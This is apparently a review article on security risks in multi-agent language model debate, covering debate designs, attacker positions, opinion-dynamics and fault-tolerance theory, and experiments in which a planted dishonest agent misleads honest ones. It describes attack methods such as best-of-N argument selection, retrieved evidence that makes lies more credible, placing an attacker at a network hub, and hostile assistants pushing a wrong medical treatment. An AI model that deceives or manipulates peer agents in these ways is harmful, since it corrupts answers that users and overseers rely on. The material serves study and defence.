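# Security risks of multi-agent debate and role-play in language model systems

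## How language model agents debate and play roles

In multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and finish with one shared answer. Researchers began publishing on it in 2023 as a way to get better answers from large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many versions also assign the agents roles, so that one argues for a position, another argues against it and a third decides.

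Debate is useful because agents can persuade each other to correct mistakes. The same exchange of messages creates security risks, because an agent can also persuade others to adopt a mistake, and hostile instructions can spread from agent to agent.

### Agents, system prompts and roles

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey of 141 studies, use a common definition of an agent: a system built on a language model that can reason, plan, remember and use tools in order to reach a goal. For debate a smaller picture will do. An agent is a language model plus some instructions plus a record of the conversation so far, sometimes with tools such as web search. Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, write it as a function:

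rᵢ(t) = Fᵢ(Mᵢ(t), Pᵢ)

Here rᵢ(t) is what agent i writes in round t, Fᵢ is its language model, Mᵢ(t) is its memory of the discussion so far, and Pᵢ is its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any conversation begins.

An agent's role is the character or function it has to take on, such as critic, expert or judge. Developers usually write the role into the system prompt. They can make a critic without retraining the model, by adding a few sentences that tell it to question the other agents' judgement. All the agents in a debate may run on the same model and differ only in those sentences.

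Under this formula, anyone who wants to steer an agent without tampering with the model itself has to add text to M or P. In a debate, the other agents write much of M.

### The standard debate

Motger and colleagues count a 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues among the founding works of the field. Its debate has no special roles. Several copies of one model go through these steps:

1. Each agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing anyone else's.
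2. The system passes every answer, reasoning included, to all the other agents.
3. Each agent writes a new answer in the light of what it has read. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
4. The system takes a vote over the last answers, and the most common one goes to the user.

The orchestrator is the component that hands out the question, passes the messages and collects the result. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that every debate system has one, whether or not its designers name it. The paper counts the opening answers as round zero, while other papers count them as round one, so "three rounds" can mean either two or three rounds of revision.

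In an invented example, three agents work out what a 50-euro coat costs after a shop cuts the price by 20 per cent and later raises it by 20 per cent. Agents A and C answer 50 because they reason that the two changes cancel out. Agent B answers 48, because the cut takes the price to 40 and a fifth of 40 is only 8. In the first round of debate, each agent reads the other two responses. A works through B's arithmetic, finds its own mistake and switches to 48. C, having read one answer of 50 and one of 48, stays at 50, and B stays at 48. In the second round, C reads two answers of 48 and switches. All three now vote for 48, whereas a vote on the opening answers would have gone two to one for 50.

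The final tally doesn't show whether C switched because it checked the arithmetic or because it went along with the majority. If B had given in to the two answers of 50 in the first round, the same procedure would have turned a right answer into a unanimous wrong one.

Motger and colleagues exclude from multi-agent debate a single agent that reviews its own work, one-way feedback, and teams whose members each do a different part of the job and pass the results along. They found that the remaining systems followed a narrow pattern in which every agent reads every other agent's full text, the arrangement stays fixed throughout, and a vote decides the outcome. They attribute this pattern to convention, since researchers had not compared the alternatives systematically.

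### Four designs that add roles

Qi and colleagues chose four well-known designs for their security tests, and each puts roles to a different use.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that later papers call Multi-Persona, which has a supporter, an opponent and a judge. The supporter speaks first, and the opponent is told to disagree, give reasons and propose its own answer. After each round, the judge decides whether a correct solution has been proposed. If so, the debate ends; if the rounds run out first, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript. The design was meant to stop a single model from sticking to its first answer when it reviews its own work. On 200 trick arithmetic questions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26% right alone, 27.5% after self-review and 37% with the debate.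 However, the judge favoured the side that ran on the same model as itself. In a newer test, *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), cooperative debate consistently beat adversarial debate.

Exchange of Thoughts casts its agents as three high-school students. Kitty catches details, Ben has top marks in mathematics, and Peter finds unusual solutions. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exchange-of-Thought*, tried four layouts for the messages between them:

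- a common logbook that all three read (9 messages a round, counting each agent's own previous answer);
- a star, with one student in the middle and the others hearing only from that one (7 messages);
- a ring, in which each student hears from one neighbour (6 messages);
- a tree, in which two students talk to each other and report to a third who sends nothing back (7 messages).

Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems barely changed, from 87.2% to 87.5%. But the layout determines which agents can send messages to which others, and this matters much more when one of the three agents is hostile.

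From the second round on, each message in this design also carries a confidence score, which is the number of times the agent has given its most frequent answer divided by the number of rounds. An agent that answers 12, 12 and 15 scores two thirds. The score is meant to warn the other agents about one that keeps changing its answer, but an agent that repeats the same wrong answer every round gets a perfect score of 1.

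*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a panel of language model referees to grade texts. All referees share one prompt with a slot for the role, which may be a member of the general public, a critic, a news author, a psychologist or a scientist. They speak in turn, all at once, or all at once with an extra model that summarises each round for everybody. On 80 questions, each with two rival answers to compare, a pair of ChatGPT referees with different roles matched the human verdict 60% of the time. A single referee matched it 53.8% of the time, as did a pair with the same role. Distinct roles therefore seem to help, although the difference is only five questions.

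*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that picks its own roles. A recruiter agent reads the task and writes descriptions of the experts it needs, which become the new agents' instructions. The experts then either confer as equals, or a solver proposes a plan and reviewers criticise it until they agree or run out of rounds. The agents carry out the plan, for example by running code or searching the web, and an evaluator compares the result with the goal. The evaluator sends feedback to the recruiter, which can change the team. Discussion caused some errors even without an attacker. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, roughly a tenth of the errors on one set of mathematics problems occurred because an agent abandoned a correct answer after another agent wrongly criticised it. Agents running on the stronger GPT-4 did not show this.

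Qi and colleagues tested somewhat modified versions of these designs. In all four versions, a single agent gives the final answer. In their Multi-Persona, an "angel" supports and a "devil" attacks, whereas Liang and colleagues had the devil open and the angel correct it. Their version of Ben merges the work of Kitty and Peter instead of joining a vote. Their ChatEval answers questions, with the "general public" agent writing a draft, the critic looking for weaknesses and the scientist writing the final version. In their AgentVerse, the evaluator delivers the answer.

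### From several answers to one

The aggregation rule determines how the agents' final answers become one. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares consensus rules with voting rules. Under consensus rules, the agents keep talking until more than 50% of them (majority), more than 66% (supermajority) or all of them (unanimity) share an answer. Two agents out of three are enough for a supermajority. Under voting rules, several answers can remain candidates until a final vote. Depending on the rule, each agent casts one vote, ranks the answers, approves as many as it likes, or divides up to 25 points among them.

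Some systems combine decision rules. Yin and colleagues require unanimity for the first five rounds and accept a majority after that, because two agents with the same mistake could otherwise end the debate early. ChatEval averages the referees' scores when the task calls for a score. Many systems leave the decision to a judge or orchestrator that is itself a language model and that a majority of the debaters cannot overrule.

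The best rule seems to depend on the model. In the legal reasoning tests of *L-MAD* (2026), consensus generally worked better for large models, those with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Voting worked better for models with 8 billion parameters, which often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning, including its flaws, when under pressure to agree.

### Why people use debate and role-play

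Debate is attractive because it needs no retraining or new data, only more runs of an existing model, and because the right answer is often already in the group. When Yin and colleagues sampled a model several times on hard questions and took the majority answer, most of the failures included at least one correct attempt that was outvoted. In a discussion, the reasoning behind that attempt may persuade the other agents. Roles should add variety, much as an editor might ask both a specialist and an ordinary reader for comments. The gain is not certain. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) found in *Should we be going MAD?* that debate raised accuracy no more than voting did for the systems of that year.

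Interest has still grown. The survey by Motger and colleagues includes 14 papers from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, with the last search in July 2025. Commercial services have also adopted the idea. xAI's *Multi Agent*, a documentation page for its Grok 4.20 model, describes a test-stage service that launches 4 or 16 agents to "discuss and collaborate" on a query. A leader agent then writes the reply. The agents also divide the searching and analysis among themselves, so the service is only partly a debate. By default, the user receives the leader's reply and tool calls but not the agents' discussion.

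### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model produces content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The attacker is the person asking. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent then obeys. The user may be innocent, as when someone asks for a summary of the week's email and one of the emails contains an order addressed to the agent. Liu and colleagues call an injection direct when it is attached to the task and indirect when it arrives in a source such as a file or email.

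Usage varies, and *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as one risk, an input that makes an agent ignore its safety rules. Distinguishing them is useful because an injected order to forward a file can contain no offensive words, so a model's training to refuse harmful requests may not be triggered.

### Five positions for an attacker

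What an attacker can do depends on where the attacker stands.

| Position | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user | The final answer, and perhaps a description of the roles and workflow | The question |
| Participant in the debate | Its own instructions and whatever the other agents send it | The answers, reasons and evidence it sends |
| Interceptor of messages | Traffic on the channels it has broken into | Those messages, including who appears to have sent them |
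| Author of a document or tool | Possibly nothing of the debate | The text of a file, email, web page, database entry or tool description |
| Controller of the orchestrator | The task, the messages it passes on and the final answers | Each agent's task, the routing, the final answer and any action the orchestrator takes |

The outside user is the weakest of these attackers, and this position is the easiest to obtain. Qi and colleagues assume a user who knows the agents' roles and the order in which they work but has no access to the models' internals, the communication protocols or the security policies. Even so, this user's question normally goes to every agent at once. A poisoned document, by contrast, may reach only the agent that opens it. Liu and colleagues point out that agents exchange their answers and not the raw output of their tools, so the document's content spreads only if that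 agent includes it in its own answer.

An attacker may also control several participants. These participants can all argue for the same wrong answer, each argue for a different one, or equivocate, which in computer science means telling different things to different agents.

Interception matters most when the agents belong to different organisations. Ko and colleagues describe an attacker who intercepts and alters messages between two agents, or who poses as a "manager" agent and gives orders to a "worker". The worker cannot easily check who is giving the orders because no shared authority vouches for identities. Their position paper sets out plausible attacks but does not measure them. An attacker who controls the orchestrator does not need to intercept messages or impersonate an agent, because they can discard the debate and return any answer they choose.

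### Three kinds of harm

The simplest harm is a wrong answer. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure it. Liu and colleagues include only the tasks that the system gets right when nobody attacks it, so that they do not count ordinary mistakes as successful attacks.

Harmful text may be accurate, and its accuracy often makes it dangerous. There is no answer key for harmfulness, so a person or another model has to judge how harmful the text is.

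An unauthorised action is something an agent does with its tools that the task did not permit. If a user asks for a summary of a folder of invoices, an agent that opens the payroll file has made an unauthorised read. An agent that emails the payroll file to a stranger has made an unauthorised write, a term that covers changes to files and actions in the outside world. The summary may still be correct in either case. Voting helps less here than with wrong answers, because the other agents can outvote a bad answer but cannot undo the reading of a file. Liu and colleagues also track a fourth effect, cost, since an attack can make the agents use far more text than the task needs.

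## Theory: how far one stubborn agent can move a group

A hostile agent in a debate can send messages, but it cannot rewrite the other agents' instructions or count the votes. Its influence depends on how readily the others change their minds and on which agents see whose messages. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this influence using a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions.

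### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

An agent's opinion in this model is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. In every round the agent forms a new opinion by taking a weighted average:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

- bᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t.
- sᵢ is its starting belief, which comes from its training and its system prompt.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, the weight it gives to that starting belief in every round.
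- αᵢ is its resistance to peers. It determines how the agent divides the remaining weight between its current opinion and the opinions of others.
- wᵢⱼ is the attention that agent i pays to agent j. The attention it pays to all its peers adds up to 1.

An agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 gives 20% of the weight to its starting belief, 40% to its current opinion and 40% to its peers. Suppose it starts out certain that an answer is wrong, while all its peers are certain that the answer is right and never change their opinions. The probability it gives that answer rises to 0.4 after one round and 0.56 after two, and settles at 0.67.

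That end point is the agent's susceptibility, ψ, the weight it ultimately gives to its peers relative to its own starting belief:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα)

Once a group has settled, each honest agent's opinion is (1 − ψ) times its starting belief plus ψ times the average opinion of the peers it listens to.

### Why agreeable agents give way

A fully agreeable agent has γ = 0, so it has no lasting attachment to its starting belief. Its susceptibility is exactly 1 for any resistance α below 1, and its settled opinion is the average of its peers' opinions.

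If one agent, the attacker, never yields, every agreeable agent connected to it, even through others, ends up with its opinion. The agreeable agent whose settled opinion is furthest from the attacker's holds an average of its peers' opinions. None of those peers is further away, so all of them must be equally far away. The same is true of their peers, and so on along the connections to the attacker, whose distance from itself is zero. The furthest distance must therefore be zero, so all these agents share the attacker's opinion. The attacker doesn't need skill or a good reputation for this, but other agents must give its opinion some weight, and the process must run long enough.

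Resistance to peers only delays the outcome. An agent with α = 0.5 that hears only the attacker halves the gap every round and has closed more than 99.9% of it after ten. With α = 0.9, about a third of the gap remains after ten rounds, but it also disappears eventually.

Stubbornness changes the end point because a stubborn agent is pulled back toward its starting belief in every round. With α = 0.5, a γ of 0.11 reduces susceptibility from 1 to 0.8, and a γ of 0.54 reduces it to 0.3. But a stubborn agent also holds on to its own mistakes when a peer corrects them.

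### Hubs, full groups and leaves

Abedini and colleagues measure the attacker's success by its share of the final opinion. They average the settled opinions of all N agents, including the attacker, and calculate how far that average moves when the attacker's position moves by one unit. They compare a star with the attacker at the hub, a fully connected group, and a star with the attacker at one of the outer positions, or leaves. If w is the attention an honest agent pays to an attacker it can hear, the shares are:

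- hub: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N
- fully connected: 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N[1 − ψ(1 − w)])
- leaf: 1/N + wψ[1 + (N − 2)ψ] / (N[1 − ψ²(1 − w)])

The table gives these values for five agents and w = 0.25, which in a full group means equal attention to each of the four others. The last column gives the susceptibility at which the attacker's share passes one half, which Abedini and colleagues count as a takeover.

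| Attacker's position | Share at ψ = 0.8 | Share at ψ = 0.3 | Takeover above ψ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Fully connected | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Leaf | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

An attacker at the hub moves the group furthest because the leaves hear nobody else, so w does not appear in the hub formula. In a full group, each honest agent also hears three honest peers, who weaken the attacker's influence even though the attacker has moved them too. An attacker at a leaf has to persuade the hub first, and the other leaves then hear only the hub's partly changed opinion. This order holds for any group of three or more whose honest agents have some attachment to their starting beliefs.

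An attacker can also take over by attracting more attention. With ψ = 0.8, its attention weight w must exceed 0.15 in a full group of five, or 0.31 if the attacker is at a leaf. With ψ = 0.3, the formula for a full group gives a threshold of 1.4, which is impossible to reach because attention cannot exceed 1.

A takeover in this sense does not necessarily change the result of a vote, because the average includes the attacker's own opinion, which makes up a fifth of it in a group of five. When the attacker's opinion has a 0.60 share in the full group, the honest agents have moved only halfway toward it. If they began certain of the right answer, they now give the right and wrong answers equal weight.

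Larger groups are safer if attention spreads out evenly. An attacker's share in a full group or at a leaf then shrinks towards zero as the group grows, while a hub attacker's share falls only to ψ. But if an attacker keeps a quarter of everyone's attention as a full group grows, its share is still 0.50 at ψ = 0.8.

### How well the model fits real agents

Abedini and colleagues compared the equation with debates among agents running on six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and the much smaller Ministral-3-14B. Groups of four, six or eight agents discussed 100 common-sense questions and 100 tasks that involved choosing the right software tool, each with five options. One agent in each group was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. All agents reported their probabilities over ten rounds, and the researchers then fitted the equation's parameters to those reports.

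The equation fit the data well. R², the proportion of the variation that the equation accounts for, ranged from 0.85 for Ministral to 0.98 for Gemini. The mean squared error was between 0.0016 and 0.020, or typical misses of roughly 4 to 14 percentage points. When the researchers fitted the equation to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, R² was still between 0.77 and 0.97.

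This test is fairly easy to pass, because opinions usually settle within ten rounds and a forecast of no further change might also score well. The instructions that set each agent's agreeableness also included numerical guidance on how far to shift its beliefs, so some of the regularity may come from the instructions rather than the language models.

On average, the results followed the predicted order of positions. The attack success rate is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, on questions that the whole group got right without an attacker. In groups of six, this rate was 65% with the attacker at the hub, 33% in a full group and 24% with the attacker at a leaf.

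Some individual results contradict the model's prediction that more agreeable honest agents are always easier to mislead. With GPT-5 mini on the tool tasks, a hub attacker misled 87% of highly agreeable agents and 64% of moderately agreeable ones, as predicted, but in a full group the order reversed, to 2% and 28%. One possible explanation is that a highly agreeable agent in a full group reads four right answers and one wrong one, and goes along with the majority. The model misses this effect because it uses a weighted average with fixed weights, which gives an answer no extra weight for being the majority's.

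The model also ignores the content of an argument. In the earlier example of the coat, agent B's correct arithmetic would carry the same weight as nonsense from B. An average also cannot produce an answer to which every agent initially gave zero probability, although a discussion might. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights leave out rhetorical dominance and the length and persuasiveness of messages.

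In one of their transcripts, a user wanted to send a text message, and all five honest agents initially chose a tool called SMS_v2. The attacker, at a leaf, claimed that this name was a distraction and that the real messaging tool was petFood. The hub changed its answer after one round, and all the others followed in the next. The equation can describe this collapse afterwards by assigning the attacker a large w, but it cannot predict which lie the agents will give that much attention.

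### Larger and less regular networks

Star networks and fully connected groups are extreme cases. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated populations of up to 100,000 agents in which some agents had far more connections than others. In each encounter, two agents each chose one of two words and scored if the words matched. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. To simulate so many agents, the researchers used response probabilities that an earlier study had extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, rather than querying a language model at every step.

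After 10,000 agents had settled on one of two words, the researchers made some of them repeat the other permanently. They then looked for the smallest committed minority that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. In the most uneven network, about half of the agents had only four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100. The median size of this smallest minority was 3% of the population when it occupied the best-connected positions, 16% when the researchers placed it at random and 35% when it occupied the least connected positions.

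Hubs are therefore the best place for an attacker in the word game too. Even a single attacker moves the group a little in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but a convention in the word game usually survives until the minority opposing it reaches a critical size. This is probably because an agent that has met mostly conforming partners keeps conforming.

The critical size also depends heavily on the language model and the words. When Llama populations had settled on the word the model favoured less, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to move them for six of the nine word pairs. In seven conditions, the entire population had to be committed. Limiting which agents could meet had opposite effects in Phi-4 and Llama populations. When randomly placed minorities worked against the favoured word, Phi-4 populations needed 29% committed agents if everybody could meet everybody,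 but only 13% if each agent had four fixed neighbours. For Llama, the requirement rose from 24% to 31%. Because the agents exchange words without giving reasons, these results concern the effects of position and numbers rather than persuasion.

### Whether debate helps when everyone is honest

The damage an attacker does must be weighed against the benefit of an honest debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that the discussion itself gains nothing on average and that the benefit comes from the vote.

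Their model resembles drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each of three agents has an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of answering correctly. Each agent draws an answer, reads all three answers including its own, and adds a matching ball to its urn for each. On average, 1.8 of the three new balls are for the right answer, so the expected chance in the next round is (3 + 1.8) / (5 + 3), which is again 60%. A particular debate may raise the chance to 75% or lower it to 37.5%, but these changes average out to zero. Mathematicians call a process a martingale when its expected next value always equals its present one.

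Voting does improve accuracy. If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Discussion can slightly reduce this benefit, because agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. In the three-agent example, the majority is right 64.8% of the time before the first exchange and 64.2% after it.

The proof assumes that the possible answers form a fixed list and that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them. It also assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this last condition, but agents arranged in a line or a ring may not.

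In experiments on seven sets of questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy alone and 76.9% when five agents voted without debating. With fully connected debate, the average was 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. A model with 32 billion parameters also gained little or nothing from debate beyond the vote on the two sets tried. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 81% alone and 99% with a vote, but only 67% after five rounds of debate. This drop is hard to explain if debate is neutral on average, and it suggests that the agents sometimes talked one another out of right answers.

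Later papers accept the theorem but dispute how far it applies. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that belief in the right answer drifts upwards if agents take account of confidence scores that tend to be higher for correct answers. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar drift when training makes agents better at criticising what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents the theorem alongside a rival theory, in which one response that strongly reflects the right idea raises the expected accuracy of the next round. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem does not apply to creative writing, because there is no fixed list of answers to count.

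An attacker also upsets the balance, but by making the honest agents less likely to be right. Choi and colleagues do not model an attacker, but the urn arithmetic extends easily to one. If one of the three agents always gives the wrong answer, the honest agents' expected chance of being right falls from 60% to 52.5% after one round and 47.7% after two. It keeps falling towards zero, but more slowly each round. As with fully agreeable agents in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this happens because nothing keeps pulling the honest agents back to their starting beliefs.

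### What fault-tolerance theory promises

Computer scientists have a much older theory of groups with unreliable members. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared the problem to that of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some may be traitors. A "Byzantine" participant may do anything, including telling different things to different people.

The classical result is that n participants can tolerate f Byzantine ones if n is at least 3f + 1. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) gives this as the exact limit for deterministic procedures in networks where messages may arrive late. If one of four participants is Byzantine, it may stay silent, so the others cannot wait for all four messages and each acts on three that match. Any two sets of three participants out of four share at least two members. At least one of these is honest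 and reports the same thing to both sides, which prevents conflicting decisions. With only three participants, each has to act on two messages, and the only member two different pairs share may be the Byzantine one.

This guarantees that the honest participants do not commit to different decisions, but not that their decision is correct. The proof also assumes that honest participants stay honest and follow the procedure whatever they hear. A dishonest debater can obey every rule and send everyone the same message. If the three honest agents in a group of four find that message convincing, they agree on the wrong answer, even though the group meets the bound and the guarantee holds.

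*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the classical theory assumes a fixed number of traitors, whereas a hostile instruction can spread and turn more agents into traitors during a run. The classical procedures are also deterministic, while language models respond partly at random.

Agents may fail to agree even without a saboteur. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on any one of the numbers they had started with. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. When the researchers added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest agents, the groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result. No number was better than another, so the saboteurs had no correct answer to argue against.

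Groups of language model agents can tolerate more malicious members than the classical bound allows. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven often coped with up to six malicious members on school mathematics problems. They can do this because an honest agent can solve the problem itself, whereas participants in the classical theory have no independent way to check a value.

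The advantage disappears if agents rely on the wrong signal. The procedure in the earlier work relies on the confidence that agents report. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier work tested this procedure on only ten hand-picked problems. They ran it on 30 common-sense questions with seven agents, one of which gave poor answers and always claimed full confidence. Average accuracy fell from 69% to 14%.

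In the proposed alternative, each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent may have. The network must also be dense enough that, in any two separate groups of agents, at least one agent has F + 1 neighbours outside its own group. Every answer that an agent keeps then scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But each agent's own language model assigns the scores, and it can give a well-argued falsehood a high score.

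## Experiments with a dishonest debater

A dishonest debater follows the rules of a debate while arguing for a wrong answer. Researchers can create one with a few lines of instructions and then count how many honest agents it misleads. Such experiments also test whether it matters how well the dishonest debater argues, a factor that the Friedkin-Johnsen equation leaves out.

### One liar among three agents

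*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang et al., 2024) describes an experiment that still serves as a benchmark for newer attacks. Three agents running on the same model held a standard debate of three rounds, including the opening answers, and decided the result by majority vote. The researchers gave one agent, the adversary, a wrong answer to each question and told it to convince the other two. They repeated this answer to the adversary in every round so that the honest agents would not persuade it to change its answer.

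The multiple-choice questions came from four sets. MMLU covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. The other two sets contain questions from medical entrance exams and questions about Supreme Court cases. The researchers drew 100 questions from each set and ran every debate five times.

The adversary lowered the vote's accuracy by between 10 and almost 40 percentage points compared with debates among three honest agents. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least affected of the five models.

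To find out whether the adversary had persuaded anyone, Amayuelas and colleagues compared the first round with the last. They used two measures:

- the change in accuracy, which is the share of questions the vote gets right in the last round minus the share it gets right in the first;
- the change in agreement with the adversary, where agreement is the share of the other agents that give the same answer as the adversary.

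If the adversary is persuasive, accuracy falls and the honest agents' agreement with the adversary rises. Accuracy could also fall without a rise in agreement if the honest agents confuse one another and switch to some third answer, and agreement could rise without affecting accuracy on questions they had wrong anyway.

The table gives averages over the four sets, from the first round to the last, with the adversary present throughout. It also includes the accuracy of the two honest agents on their own.

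| Model | Vote correct (%) | Honest agents correct (%) | Agreement with the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67 → 67 | 74 → 73 | 30 → 22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47 → 23 | 56 → 31 | 24 → 59 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 → 18 | 48 → 26 | 20 → 59 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 41 → 27 | 49 → 35 | 23 → 47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 44 → 33 | 53 → 40 | 27 → 45 |

With GPT-3.5 and Llama, the honest agents lost almost half of their right answers in two rounds of discussion. GPT-4o appears almost immune, but it played both the honest agents and the adversary, so the result could reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defense. As the adversary, it often failed to give the wrong answer it had been assigned. On MMLU, its first answer was correct in 33% of cases and its last answer in 16%. These correct first answers probably also explain some of the fall in agreement, since an adversary that starts with the right answer initially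 agrees with most of the group.

### The cost of a lost vote

An adversary can lower the accuracy of a vote without persuading anybody, because it occupies a seat that an honest agent could have had. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate the cost for a simple case in which each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Three honest agents produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

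0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If one of the three always votes for a wrong answer, both of the others have to be right:

0.8² = 0.64

The group's accuracy drops from 89.6% to 64%, even though no agent has changed its answer. This calculation counts ties as failures. In 32% of cases, one honest agent is right and the other is wrong, and the vote is a three-way tie if the two wrong votes go to different options. Breaking these ties at random would raise accuracy, but it would stay below 75% even if all of these cases were ties.

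The experiment shows this effect in the first round, before the agents had read one another's answers, when the vote was already 8 to 11 points less accurate than the average honest agent. The gap is smaller than the calculated 16 points, probably because agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes and because the adversaries sometimes gave the right answer. With GPT-4o, the vote was no less accurate in the last round than in the first, so most of the damage seems to have come from replacing an honest agent with an adversary. With the other four models, the honest agents' own accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points once the discussion began, which that replacement cannot explain.

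Some of that fall might have happened without an adversary, since accuracy also dropped in some of the honest debates that Choi and colleagues studied. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap*, found similar declines even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Agents often gave up correct answers in response to a peer's reasoning. Measuring the adversary's persuasion therefore requires comparing the change between the first and last rounds with the same change in an honest debate.

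A single dishonest agent does less harm in a larger group. If one of five agents always votes for the wrong answer and the other four are each right 80% of the time, the chance of a correct majority is 82%, compared with 94% for five honest agents. With seven agents, the figures are 90% and 97%.

A judge avoids the problem of the lost vote, but the adversary then needs to convince only the judge. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, study a single exchange in which one agent gives a true answer from TruthfulQA and another vigorously defends a false one. A judge running on the same kind of model picks the winner. Their measure, the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate, accounts for both how often the liar wins and how confident the judge is.

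### Better arguments, more agents and more rounds

Amayuelas and colleagues tried to make the adversary more convincing in two ways. With best-of-N selection, the adversary writes several arguments and another model compares each with a one-line defence of the right answer. The adversary then sends the argument that did best. With retrieval, the adversary receives web text related to the question before it writes.

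On TruthfulQA, the attack was moderately more effective when the adversary selected its arguments. Between the first and last rounds, the GPT-4o vote gained 3 points under the ordinary attack but lost 5 points with selection. The GPT-3.5 vote lost 26 points under the ordinary attack and 32 with selection. Retrieval helped the GPT-4o adversary by only 2 points and made the GPT-3.5 adversary slightly less effective.

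Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, found stronger evidence that selection and retrieval help a dishonest debater. They placed one adversary in a debate that relied on coherent, confident and misleading arguments instead of the usual prompt tricks. This agent reduced the system's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Both techniques amplified the attack by making flawed arguments seem more credible. Retrieval did so even when the retrieved material was poor, which suggests that the appearance of evidence can be enough to make an argument more credible.

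Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates of up to nine rounds on TruthfulQA and found that honest agents that abandoned the right answer did not return to it. When they increased the group from two agents to six, the vote became more accurate, as the lost-seat calculation predicts. Accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion, so the larger group diluted the adversary's vote but did not stop it from persuading other agents. Kraidia and colleagues also report that adding agents or rounds did not reliably help.

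Additional agents can make matters worse if they are dishonest too. In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) had four assistants recommend the same wrong treatment to an AI doctor. The researchers classed 98% to 100% of the doctor's prescriptions on 50 clinical questions as harmful.

These figures are weak evidence of persuasion. The study counts any departure from the guideline as harmful, including a small difference in dose, and gives no results for a doctor without hostile assistants. The 100% figure comes from a doctor that the researchers programmed to accept the assistants' consensus once enough of them agreed. In preliminary runs with only two hostile assistants, a doctor told to respect the majority prescribed correctly, while a doctor without that instruction did not. Pressure from the assistants is unlikely to explain that pattern, and the researchers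 note that the independent doctor often named the right drug but got the dose wrong.

### An outsider from another model family

Many developers mix models in a debate, hoping they will make different mistakes. An added model can correct errors that the others share, but it can also mislead them. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* by changing one agent in a group of three.

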